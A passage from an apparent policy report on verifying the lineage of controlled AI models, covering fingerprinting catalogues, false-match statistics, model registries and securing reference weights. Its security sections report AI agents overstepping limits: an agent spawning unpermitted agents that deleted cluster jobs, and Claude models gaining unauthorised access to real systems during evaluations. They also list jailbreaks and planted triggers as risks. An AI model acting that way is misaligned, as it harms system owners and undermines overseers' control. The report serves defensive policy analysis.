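The Constitution accepts three kinds of evidence for a relationship: official documentation in which the publisher names the parent and the method; direct verification of the files by matching hashes, comparing them layer by layer or repeating the derivation; and outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. A high similarity score is not enough, even when it comes from the weights. The line between direct verification and a similarity score is not sharp, since a layer-by-layer comparison also measures similarity.

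If the evidence is unclear, the Constitution labels the pair independent. Cisco reasons that a false link leads straight to an accusation, while manual reviews and licensing audits will catch a missed one. This is sensible for licence disputes between companies but less convincing for controlled models, because there may be no second review after the registry has cleared the service in B. A third label, "unresolved", would avoid both errors.

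The registry should also record how one model descends from another, since distillation may not breach a law on transferring weights. The Constitution counts formal distillation as descent, but not training on another model's synthetic text alone. An operator who trained a model on a million answers collected from C's service could plausibly call this either formal distillation or training on synthetic text.

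Above all, nobody should record a similarity score in the registry as a relationship between models. Suppose an analyst sees that the service in B scores high against C's model and records it as a relative of that model. The next service that resembles the one in B will then seem to match a known relative of a controlled model, and one doubtful score will be treated as evidence against two companies.

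### The working catalogues

Cisco released its Model Provenance Kit, a free program for comparing models, on 30 April 2026 (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 30 April 2026). The kit came with fingerprints of about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers, ranging from 135 million to over 70 billion parameters. A user can compare two models or search the whole collection for the closest matches to a given model.

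The kit first compares the models' published designs. According to Cisco, it can classify two models as related at this stage if their designs are identical, which is hard to reconcile with the Constitution. A custodian of controlled models should skip that shortcut. When the designs don't settle the matter, the kit combines five signals from the weights into a score between 0 and 1:

- the geometric relations between the vectors that represent individual tokens
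- the distribution of those vectors' lengths
- the values in the normalisation layers, small layers that fine-tuning barely changes
- the way the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the direct similarity of a sample of corresponding weights

Shuffling the model's internal coordinates, the disguise that defeats a stored refusal vector, should leave the first two signals intact but ruin the last. Cisco's list of hard test cases doesn't include a deliberately disguised copy, so it's unknown how well the combined score would detect one.

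With a threshold of 0.70, the kit misclassified four pairs on a benchmark of 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. The four involved extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers of half the width, or rebuilding the vocabulary, so they all seem to be related pairs that the kit missed. If so, it made no false matches among the 56 unrelated pairs. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that falsely matches 5% of unrelated pairs would still make no false matches on a sample this size about one time in eighteen.

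The kit needs the weights but runs on an ordinary processor, so C could compute its own fingerprint without sending the weights anywhere. The catalogue that Cisco used for research had grown to 184 models by 5 August 2026.

VAIL's catalogue is much larger, with 1,159 models on 27 July 2026, and it fingerprints models by their behaviour instead of their weights. VAIL's program feeds a model a fixed set of tokens, uses the resulting logits to approximate how the model maps inputs to outputs, and condenses that approximation into a vector. Because it needs logits, it can't fingerprint a service that returns only text. Both catalogues consist mostly of open models.

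#### The Nemotron and Qwen study

In August 2026 Cisco and VAIL tested whether their catalogues match the known ancestry of models. They chose Nemotron, a family of models from the American chip maker NVIDIA, because its members have different documented ancestors. NVIDIA built some from the weights of Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, some from those of Meta's Llama, and some from its own. It trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a DeepSeek model that was itself based on Qwen, so the two firms grouped it with the Qwen descendants.

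For each Nemotron model, they found the nearest neighbours in each catalogue (15 in Cisco's and 100 in VAIL's) and calculated the share that were Qwen models.

| Documented origin of the weights | Qwen share, Cisco's catalogue | Qwen share, VAIL's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
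| Share expected by chance | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The order is as expected in both catalogues. The shares were shuffled among the three groups 100,000 times to test whether the order could be due to chance. Judging by the reported p-values, no shuffle produced as strong an ordering in Cisco's catalogue, and only one did in VAIL's.

The groups overlap a great deal, which the averages don't show. In VAIL's catalogue, the Qwen share for models built from Qwen weights ranged from 0% to 54%, so at least one true descendant had no Qwen model among its hundred nearest neighbours. In Cisco's, the share ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built from Qwen weights and for models built from NVIDIA's own. This may be partly because a model's closest neighbours include other Nemotron models, which don't count as Qwen. Nobody could use these shares to decide where a single model came from.

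The study also doesn't show why the models resemble each other. NVIDIA's own models have more Qwen neighbours than expected in VAIL's catalogue but not in Cisco's. Training on text written by Qwen models, which NVIDIA says it did for some of its models, could explain this, but so could differences between the catalogues. Many of the Nemotron models are close variants of one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would. The models' documented history may also be incomplete.

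The result suggests that signs of a model's ancestry can survive when another company retrains and renames it. It doesn't provide a false-match rate that the officials in A could use in court.

#### A catalogue for $34

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, built a catalogue using only models' answers. He asked 165 models for one-word replies, such as a random number, a colour or an animal, in four languages, and used the distribution of each model's replies as its fingerprint. This took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44. To test whether a service runs a particular model, he compares the service's replies with that model's reference fingerprint. When the threshold is set to make the two error rates equal, the test wrongly accepts 7.3% of other models and rejects the same share of genuine ones. The method assigned models to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

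Several of the findings affect how a registry should be kept. The same model often had different fingerprints when two companies hosted it, and in 10 of 34 such pairs the fingerprints were further apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. C's entry should therefore come from C's own machines and record the serving software. A model's answers can also fail to show its ancestry. One Nemotron model with documented Llama ancestry was closer to Qwen than to any Llama model. Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer, and these may include many of the models governments would want to control.

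The most striking match was between an open Qwen model and a flagship model that the company Writer markets as its own. The two were as close as two samples from the same model typically are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. Caution is warranted because he found the match by comparing all 13,530 possible pairs of the 165 models.

### Searching without accusing by chance

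A search compares the suspect with every entry, and every comparison is another chance of a false match. Suppose a registry has *N* entries, each with the same probability *p* of falsely matching an unrelated suspect. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 0.001 and VAIL's 1,159 entries, the chance of at least one false match is about 69%, and the expected number of false matches is *Np*, or 1.16. So a test that is wrong only once in a thousand comparisons will usually produce a false match when run against the whole catalogue. To hold the chance to 1%, the custodian needs a false-match rate of about 0.01/1,159, or 0.0000086, per entry.

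That last figure holds even without independence, because the chance of any false match can never exceed *Np*. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) uses the same bound for registries of images. With ten million registered images, keeping false matches to 1% of searches requires a false-match rate of one in a billion per comparison.

In practice, the errors are not independent. When the image study searched a shop's product catalogue, many of the most persistent false matches were variants of a single design, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones. Grouping the variants together in the registry mattered more than the choice of matching method. Models also come in variants, so a search should first report the family and then try to identify the specific model. The second step is necessary because a law may control C's largest model but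 not its small on-device version.

Bigger registries also contain closer lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an earlier face recognition experiment with collections of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which each doubling of the collection reduced accuracy by about the same amount. The scores of true matches hardly change as a collection grows, but the highest score among the wrong people rises. By the same logic, a threshold that works for Cisco's first 150 models may be too low for a registry of 1,159.

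It is also hard to prove that a method has such a low false-match rate. Under the ranking formula from the invented case, even 1,159 unrelated comparison models can't produce a p-value below 0.00086. The search needs a p-value a hundred times lower, 0.0000086, which would take about 116,000 unrelated models. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, but a great many of them are derivatives of a few base models. Face-recognition researchers sometimes fit a curve to the highest scores and extrapolate, as *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) describes. A registry could do the same, but its error rate would then depend on an assumption about the highest scores, and it would have too few of those to check the assumption.

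With a 1% false-match rate per search, most leads can be false. If an institute screens 1,000 services, of which five descend from a controlled model, it can expect about ten false leads among the other 995. Even if it catches all five, about two-thirds of its leads will be false.

A match from a search should therefore count only as a lead. The tester can follow it up by naming one parent in advance and running a single comparison against it with fresh prompts. If the search and the second test each had a false-match rate of 0.001 and made independent errors, the chance that an unrelated model would pass both against some entry would fall to about 0.1%. The true figure is probably higher, because two models that learned from much the same text could falsely match in both tests. When the officials suspect C's model from the start, they don't need the search.

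### When the true parent is missing

A simple search always returns the nearest entry, which belongs to another model if the real parent isn't in the registry. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study of the models inside coding agents, deals with this by deciding separately which registered model fits best and whether it fits well enough to accept.

The second decision is difficult. In one DistDNA experiment, Hu and colleagues set a distance threshold meant to accept 95% of answers from registered models, but it also accepted 83.5% of answers from unregistered ones. Adding a small classifier trained to detect unregistered models reduced that figure to 52%. Making the classifier stricter reduced it to 18%, but 15.5% of the registered models' answers were then rejected.

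*CAPTA* (2026), a method for identifying the models behind AI agents, did better with 20 registered models and 5 unknown ones, but had the same trade-off. Raising the limit on rejected registered models from 1% to 10% increased the share of unknown models it detected from 80% to 94.5%, but lowered its accuracy on registered models from 98.6% to 89.8%.

In the invented case, suppose that the company in B secretly retrained an open model. Its claim to have trained a model from scratch is then false, but it didn't copy C's model. If the registry holds only ten controlled models, C's may well be the closest match, because C and the makers of the open model trained on similar text. If the registry also includes the open model, that model should rank first, and the suspicion against B mostly disappears. Cisco cites a real case of this kind, in which the coding company Cursor built its Composer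 2 model partly on the open Chinese model Kimi 2.5.

So a registry of controlled models has to include many uncontrolled ones. It needs the widely used open base models and, as far as possible, the closed models of C's rivals. It also needs any model C has released openly, because a lawful derivative of C's open model could resemble C's controlled one more than it resembles any competitor's. These entries can also serve as comparison models in later tests.

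Adding uncontrolled models to the registry raises the chance of a false match, but a false match with an uncontrolled model gets nobody into trouble. With ten controlled entries and a false-match rate of 0.001 for each, the chance of a false match with at least one of them is about 1%, however many uncontrolled models the registry holds.

An operator could merge C's model with an open one so that a search ranks the open parent as the closest match. Chen and colleagues found that merged image models lie between their parents, in an order that follows the mixing proportions. A search should therefore report every entry above the threshold, not just the closest.

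A search that finds no match is weak evidence that a model is unrelated to those in the registry, because a heavily altered derivative may not match its base model. LineagePrint assigned lightly altered descendants to the right base model in 551 of 576 batches, but only 1 of 360 batches from models heavily retrained towards a particular style. Chen and colleagues suggest adding unknown generators as new branches. When they grouped the unidentified batches automatically and registered each group, LineagePrint assigned later batches to the right group 76% of the time. The officials in A could likewise file the B service's fingerprint as "origin unknown" on the day they first notice the service, and compare it again whenever a new model enters the registry.

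The threshold for "unknown" also depends on how the tester collects the material. LineagePrint raised false alarms on 2% of batches when the calibration images had gone through the same compression and resizing as the suspect model's, and on 35% when they had not. For a chat service, the equivalent precaution is to collect answers from known models through a similar interface.

### What a national registry would add

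Volunteers can catalogue open models, but only a law can make C's competitors hand over fingerprints of closed ones. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed proposal for a compulsory registry. It proposes that national governments keep a confidential database of the most capable models and require developers to register each model before its public release.

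A model would qualify under any of several thresholds. The example values are 10^26 training operations, 10^14 tokens of training data, or 10^12 parameters active in use. Models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields, such as nuclear technology or biological sequences, would qualify at 10^23 operations. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. Businesses would have to check that any qualifying model they use is registered, and developers who failed to register would face fines tied to their turnover.

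The entry would list the developer, the model's size, its training data and computing power, a general description of its design, its security measures and the results of any safety tests. The recommended fields include neither weights nor a fingerprint. McKernon and colleagues found registries operating or planned in New York City, China and the European Union, and these collect even less technical detail. Under any of these schemes, A's government would know that C's model exists and perhaps how large it is, but could not recognise it if it appeared under another name.

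A duty to file fingerprints would fill that gap and give every fingerprint an official date. It would also bring in the closed rival models that the registry needs for comparison. The government could also prescribe one method and, when that method changes, have developers recompute their fingerprints as part of the twice-yearly update.

Parts of the proposal would need to change. Registration before public release is too late for this purpose, since a thief can take the weights while the developer is still testing the model. The duty to register a controlled model should begin when training ends. McKernon and colleagues would also let developers group similar models into a family and file full details only for the most capable versions. That saves paperwork, but a suspect model may be derived from a less capable version, so each version should have at least its own hash and fingerprint.

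They also want the registry to collect only information that developers already have. Producing a fingerprint is extra work, though not much with a program like Cisco's. LLMPrint needs far more computing.

A false fingerprint would be harder to notice than a false company address. C could file a fingerprint computed from the wrong model, by mistake or on purpose, and the registry would look complete until a dispute arose. An inspector who watched C compute the fingerprint from the hashed file still wouldn't know whether the file held the right model, so the inspector should also check that the model in the file gives the same answers as the public service.

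The law would bind only developers under A's jurisdiction. If the company in B built on a closed model from its own country, that model's fingerprint would be missing from A's registry, and C's model might again be the closest match. McKernon and colleagues recommend that national registries follow common standards and eventually share information. For fingerprints, countries would at least have to agree on a method and let each other run searches against their entries.

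## Protecting reference copies and fingerprints

A government controls a model to limit who has its weights, and every reference copy stores those weights in one more place. If someone steals a reference copy, the system meant to detect the model's spread will have caused it to spread, and nobody can undo that.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two other things a thief needs to use stolen weights: enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

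At worst, a stolen fingerprint helps the operator in B disguise a derivative, so good commercial security is enough for most fingerprints. Secret questions need more protection, and a runnable copy needs far more than either.

### What can go wrong when outsiders handle a model

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran a taskforce on this problem with funding from Google. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on its three workshops and on consultations, which involved 39 experts in all. They describe seven kinds of risk:

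- Model theft: someone copies the weights, or distils the model through its answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets the unaltered model to ignore its safety training.
- Accidental exposure: someone releases sensitive material by mistake.
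- Credential compromise: an attacker gets in with an evaluator's password or key.
- Access persistence: an outsider's access continues after it should have ended.

They treat weaponisation, the use of the model to do harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven. Their access-risk matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. H means an attack would be much harder without that access, M means the access helps, and L means it contributes little. A dash means no rating is given.

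| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accident | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Reading the weights and internals | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Changing the weights and internals | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration, such as hidden instructions | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
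| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computers that run the model | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. A tester who only queries C's model falls in the top row. A custodian who stores a copy falls in the second row, where theft and accidental exposure both rate high, and one who also runs the model falls in the bottom row as well. Testing a model's lineage doesn't require changing its weights, so the custodian can refuse to let anyone change them and avoid the row with the most high ratings.

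Accidental exposure has already happened to a leading model. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone soon posted the full weights on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

The matrix doesn't fully fit a custodian. It has no rating for persistence where an outsider can read the weights, but a custodian is meant to keep that access for years. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data and give up access when they finish, but a custodian's job is to keep both. Their study covers only independent evaluators and researchers, not regulators or law enforcement, so a national institute would need its own analysis, including of the risk that its government would want to use the model.

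### RAND's security levels

RAND's report is the usual standard for protecting model weights. It sorts attackers by their resources and describes the security level needed to stop each group. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, a record of who opened the weights |
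| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, strong encryption, searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, approval by several people, software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network or special tamper-proof devices, nobody ever alone with the system |

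RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The levels are rough benchmarks, not a certification scheme. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

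In the invented case, the company in B may have its government's help, so C's model needs at least SL4. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the top level. Much of the difficulty comes from having to keep models online to serve customers, whereas a reference copy can stay in a safe. A custodian could therefore protect a stored copy better than C can protect its working ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for data centres.

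One of RAND's measures conflicts with outside custody. At SL3 it bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and at SL4 it bars all third parties. A developer who followed it strictly could not deposit a copy with anyone. The rule would have to count the custodian's vault as one of the developer's own protected sites and hold it to the same standard.

### What developers and institutes meet in 2026

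*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, gives an outsider's estimate that the leading developers are at roughly SL3. Google DeepMind has said it implemented SL2 security, as its safety framework recommends, but most developers don't state a level.

Anthropic's description of its own defences suggests that the estimate is, if anything, generous. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's summary of the company's 186-page document, describes protections meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using software flaws that nobody else knows about. Anthropic states that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers. It lists ten controls on its weights, including approval by two people and limits on outgoing data, but the public version withholds caveats on six of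 them without identifying which six. Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Outside contractors have been a weak point. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few workers at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. Nobody took any weights, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model was exposed for about two weeks.

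No testing institute appears to have said publicly which level it meets. Someone has to inspect the institute's vault before C hands over a copy, because a good reputation for testing models is little evidence that the institute can keep out foreign intelligence services.

### Storing a copy

The safest reference copy is the one nobody makes. Suppose, with invented figures, that each site holding a copy has an independent 2% chance of a theft every year. The chance of at least one theft across four sites is

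1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078

or 7.8% a year. Over ten years it grows to about 55%, compared with 18% for a single site. The weakest site matters most, because thieves can choose where to strike. If one of the four has a 10% yearly risk and the others 2%, the total rises to about 15%.

Unless C deletes its own copies, a custodian's copy adds to the risk from C's. One reason to keep more than one reference copy is that a fire or a failed disk could destroy the only one. But if C still has the model, it can supply a replacement, which the custodian can check against the hash made at the start.

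The custodian should then encrypt the copy and keep it disconnected from any network. A two-trillion-parameter model takes up 4 terabytes, which are unreadable without the key. The custodian still has to guard the key, which is only 32 bytes long at the strength RAND recommends, so anyone who sees it can write it on a slip of paper and carry it out.

#### Dividing the key

The custodian can avoid depending on one key holder by dividing the key into shares. With a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, any two of three people can rebuild the key, while one person alone learns nothing about it. The method works because two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't.

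Take a toy example in which the key is a number from 0 to 10, and all sums wrap around at 11, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. If the key is 7, the custodian picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line

*y* = 7 + 5*x*

The three holders receive the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which after wrapping are 1, 6 and 0. By combining their values, the first two holders can see that *y* rises by 5 at each step. Going back one step to *x* = 0 gives 1 − 5 = −4, which wraps around to 7, the key. The first holder alone knows only that the line has the value 1 at *x* = 1. Exactly one slope fits each of the eleven possible keys, so this share rules none of them out. Real keys use the same arithmetic with much larger numbers.

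Suppose, again with invented figures, that each share has an independent 5% chance of falling into a thief's hands. The thief needs at least two, so the chance of exposure is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single undivided key. Requiring all three shares would cut the risk to about 0.01%, but one lost share would then lock everyone out. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing a share or refusing to cooperate, that would happen about 14% of the time. With two of three, it would happen 0.7% of the time.

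These figures depend on the holders being independent. Three officials in one ministry are not fully independent, because they use the same computer network and answer to the same minister. A 1% chance that a single event exposes all their shares would raise the total risk from 0.7% to about 1.7%. An institute in A, an international body and C would be more independent, though any two of them could open the copy without the third.

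A thief also needs the encrypted disks, so the risk in any one year is lower still. But a thief who has the disks can wait many years for the shares. If the custodian notices the theft, it should encrypt its remaining copy with a new key and have the holders destroy their old shares, so that the stolen disks can't be decrypted.

### People and records

No one should be alone with an unlocked copy. Under RAND's SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, at most 50 people can work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 can make full copies. A custodian that runs a few tests a year can manage with far fewer. At SL4, even two people together can't reach the machines without someone else's approval. This protects against collusion between colleagues, and a custodian could get much the same protection by choosing the two people from different organisations.

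Supervision does less to protect what the staff learn. Anyone who runs C's model sees its architecture and perhaps some of C's tricks for running it efficiently. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can pass on some know-how of this kind. C will care who these people work for next, especially if they might join a rival.

The custodian should record every use of the copy in a log that nobody can edit. RAND suggests sending the log over a one-way link to a separate machine, so an intruder who controls the main system can't rewrite it. The log must also cover every user. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose use of AI systems was neither logged nor monitored. A software agent working for this employee started further agents without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of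 jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The company discovered the agents only because of the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

A custodian can also use the log to let B's experts check later that the tester didn't run the comparison twenty times and report the best result. The log needs its own protection because it will contain the secret questions and the reference's answers.

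### Guarding fingerprints and questions

Secret questions usually stop being secret through use, because in a black-box test the tester sends them to the operator's own servers, and the operator can keep them. C should therefore make several independent sets before the deposit. The custodian should encrypt each set separately, open only one per test, and retire it afterward, even if the operator doesn't seem to have noticed the test.

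Fingerprint questions take little storage, but generating them can take a lot of computing time. LLMPrint took 60 hours to generate a set for an eight-billion-parameter model. If that time grows in proportion to model size, a set for a two-trillion-parameter model would take about 15,000 hours on one graphics processor, or 39 days on sixteen. White-box fingerprints don't lose their value with use the way questions do, because the tester compares them with the suspect model's weights without showing them to the operator.

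Someone may also try to alter a fingerprint rather than steal it. Replacing its vector in the registry could clear the operator in B or incriminate a company that has never used C's model. A hash held elsewhere will reveal the change but can't restore the original, so the custodian also needs a backup. Fingerprints are harmless enough that a few extra copies do more good than harm, unlike extra copies of the weights.

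### Running the copy

Dividing the key protects a copy only while nobody is using it. To run the model, the holders have to combine their shares so that the machines can decrypt the weights and load them into the processors' memory. A thief who controls the machines can then steal the weights without any shares. If, for illustration, each test session carried a 1% risk of theft, ten sessions would carry a 9.6% risk, compared with 0.7% for the divided key. Processors that keep the weights encrypted outside the chip can reduce this risk, though RAND noted in 2024 that the versions for graphics processors did not resist physical attack.

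RAND's other remedy is to limit how much data can leave. One arrangement at SL3 lets approved staff run any program next to the weights but lets only 400 kilobytes an hour out. At that rate, removing 4 terabytes would take more than 1,100 years. RAND advises planning as if the useful part of the weights were at most a tenth of their full size, because a thief can do well with a compressed or partial copy. Removing a tenth would still take over a century.

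Lineage testing suits such a limit better than most uses of a model do. The reference's first tokens on 3,000 prompts fit into an hour's allowance, and so does a refusal vector. The custodian should still review each program before it runs, because a program that looks harmless can leak weights if someone runs it often enough. RAND gives the example of a program that returns a single weight on request.

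The safest place to run the copy is a closed room with its own network. RAND describes such rooms as having machines without cameras, microphones or wireless parts, and a ban on bringing in phones or storage devices. At SL5, armed guards protect the site and staff inspect the equipment about once a week for bugs and swapped cables. Prompts go in on one disk, and results come out on another after someone has read them. If the officials in A have obtained the suspect's weights, the tester should open that file on separate machines, because whoever prepared it could have hidden malicious code in it. The tester should bring only its fingerprint into the room where C's model runs.

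The room also has to keep the model from reaching outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and they reached the internet because of a configuration mistake in an outside evaluator's environment. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A lineage test needs neither the internet nor any tools, so the custodian can leave out the network connection entirely to ensure that a wrong setting can't put the model online.

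### What a testing site needs

A custodian that only stores the weights on disks can't run most of the tests. The main exception is comparing compact records of the weights, which an ordinary server can compute by reading the file piece by piece. To get answers or internal states from the model, the custodian needs enough fast memory to hold all the weights at once.

The weights of a two-trillion-parameter model take up 4 terabytes. NVIDIA's B300, a processor for AI data centres, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill fourteen of them. Running the model takes some further memory, so the minimum would be about two servers with eight processors each. Storing the weights at half the precision would halve the requirement, but it can change the model's answers, so the tester should use the same precision as C. The custodian also needs people who know how to operate C's serving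 software.

Once the model is running, most tests are quick. Collecting one token for each of 3,000 prompts takes minutes, and the same machines can then run the open comparison models one after another. The exception is the method by Kuditipudi and colleagues that repeats part of the training. If each of the sixteen processors performs 10^15 operations a second, one rerun of 10^24 operations would take about two years.

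Nobody seems to have published a price for such a site, but staff would probably cost more than equipment. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes a security team of at least two dozen people, and for SL4 about 100. Assuming $500,000 per server and $200,000 per person per year, the two servers would cost $1 million and the SL4 team $20 million every year. RAND's benchmarks were meant for whole AI companies, which have many more systems to defend, so a custodian with one vault and one test room might need only a fraction of that team. It would still need guards and specialists on call all year, even though it would run only a handful of tests.

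Sharing the equipment would save money, but RAND advises that, from SL3 upwards, machines that hold the weights should not also do less secure work. The servers would therefore stand idle between tests. Renting doesn't solve the problem either, because RAND doubts that standard cloud services can meet SL4.

A custodian that can't afford its own site could bring its sealed copy to C and run it there. C already has large enough machines and keeps the same weights on them, so thieves would gain no new place to attack. But C would then control the equipment that produces the evidence.

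## The developer as custodian and tester

Company C could keep the reference and run the test itself, on machines it already owns. This is the default for any closed model today, and the case for keeping it is strong.

C already has the weights, servers and security staff, so nobody has to make a new copy or pay to guard one. Outside organisations also have security problems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, disclosed two near-misses that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation known to hold C's weights would attract more determined attackers.

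C also knows its model better than anyone else, including which versions exist, which chat format each one uses, and the order of its training data. An outsider who gets the chat format wrong can make a good test no better than guessing, as happened when researchers reran the agreement test. If a fingerprinting method fails, C can compute a new fingerprint the same day.

C also has records of who has queried its model, which an outside custodian lacks. These records can reveal an attempt to copy the model before the copy exists. Anthropic relied on such records in February 2026, when it publicly accused three Chinese rivals of copying its models.

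### The accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models, in order to improve their own. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

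Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, signs of shared infrastructure, and metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. In some cases, other firms had seen the same behaviour on their platforms. Anthropic matched the metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

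None of this evidence came from a lineage test. Anthropic uses "behavioral fingerprinting" to mean software that looks for suspicious patterns in incoming requests, not a comparison of two models. Anthropic's records can show who asked the questions, but not what the companies did with the answers or how much their models improved as a result. Yet it states that the rapid progress of such labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. A lineage test might have shown that a rival's model had learned from Claude, but not how much of the model's progress came from doing so.

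Such a test was at least possible, since DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models. It would have worked best if Anthropic had planted a mark in Claude's answers beforehand. In the PROSE experiments, small student models picked up planted sentence structures from only 1,000 training examples, so even DeepSeek's share of the exchanges might have been enough to pass on the mark. Without a mark, the tester would have needed to rely on similarities of style, which are weaker evidence.

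Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution either. The company said it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it released only totals, descriptions and one approximate example prompt. It may have good reason to withhold the account records, since they would help others avoid detection. But an independent expert would want to see them, because one reseller ran more than 20,000 of these accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

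None of the three companies appears to have published a detailed reply. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026), a business lecturer at Monash University Malaysia, questions the legal basis of the complaint rather than the facts. Karim points out that copyright generally requires a human author, so on the traditional view, training a model on another model's answers does not infringe copyright. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but complains that these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Export law has a similar gap. In the invented case, even perfect records of the operator in B collecting answers would not show that any weights had left A.

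### Why the developer might want a match, or not want one

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. It also supports export controls on advanced chips, and in its post it presents the campaigns as a reason to keep those controls. The accusation could still be true, but readers had to take the word of a company that stood to gain if they believed it.

A developer that runs its own lineage tests has the same interest and many more choices to make. Suppose C tries 20 combinations of method, prompt format and comparison models on an innocent rival, each with a 1% chance of a false match. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 18%. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers who are sure that a rival has copied them will tend to blame a negative result on a badly set up test and try again.

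If C's weights have leaked, C has the opposite incentive. Matching weights would show that it failed to protect a controlled model, and it could lose customers or an export licence. Distillation through the public service would be much less embarrassing. C could therefore run only behavioural tests, which may well show a match in either case, and announce that the operator in B had distilled its model. An honest investigation would also compare the weights, if anyone could obtain the suspect's.

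C may also want to protect a licensee. Suppose a foreign cloud company hosts C's model with A's permission, and the suspect's weights came from the company's servers. Publishing the match would expose a paying licensee and raise questions about why C trusted it. C could settle the matter privately, and the officials in A might never hear of it.

C can also mislead without publishing anything false, by choosing what to report. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. In it, Anthropic said that figure was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.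 In a lineage dispute, C could similarly report "no match" for a score just short of the threshold.

### Keeping old checkpoints

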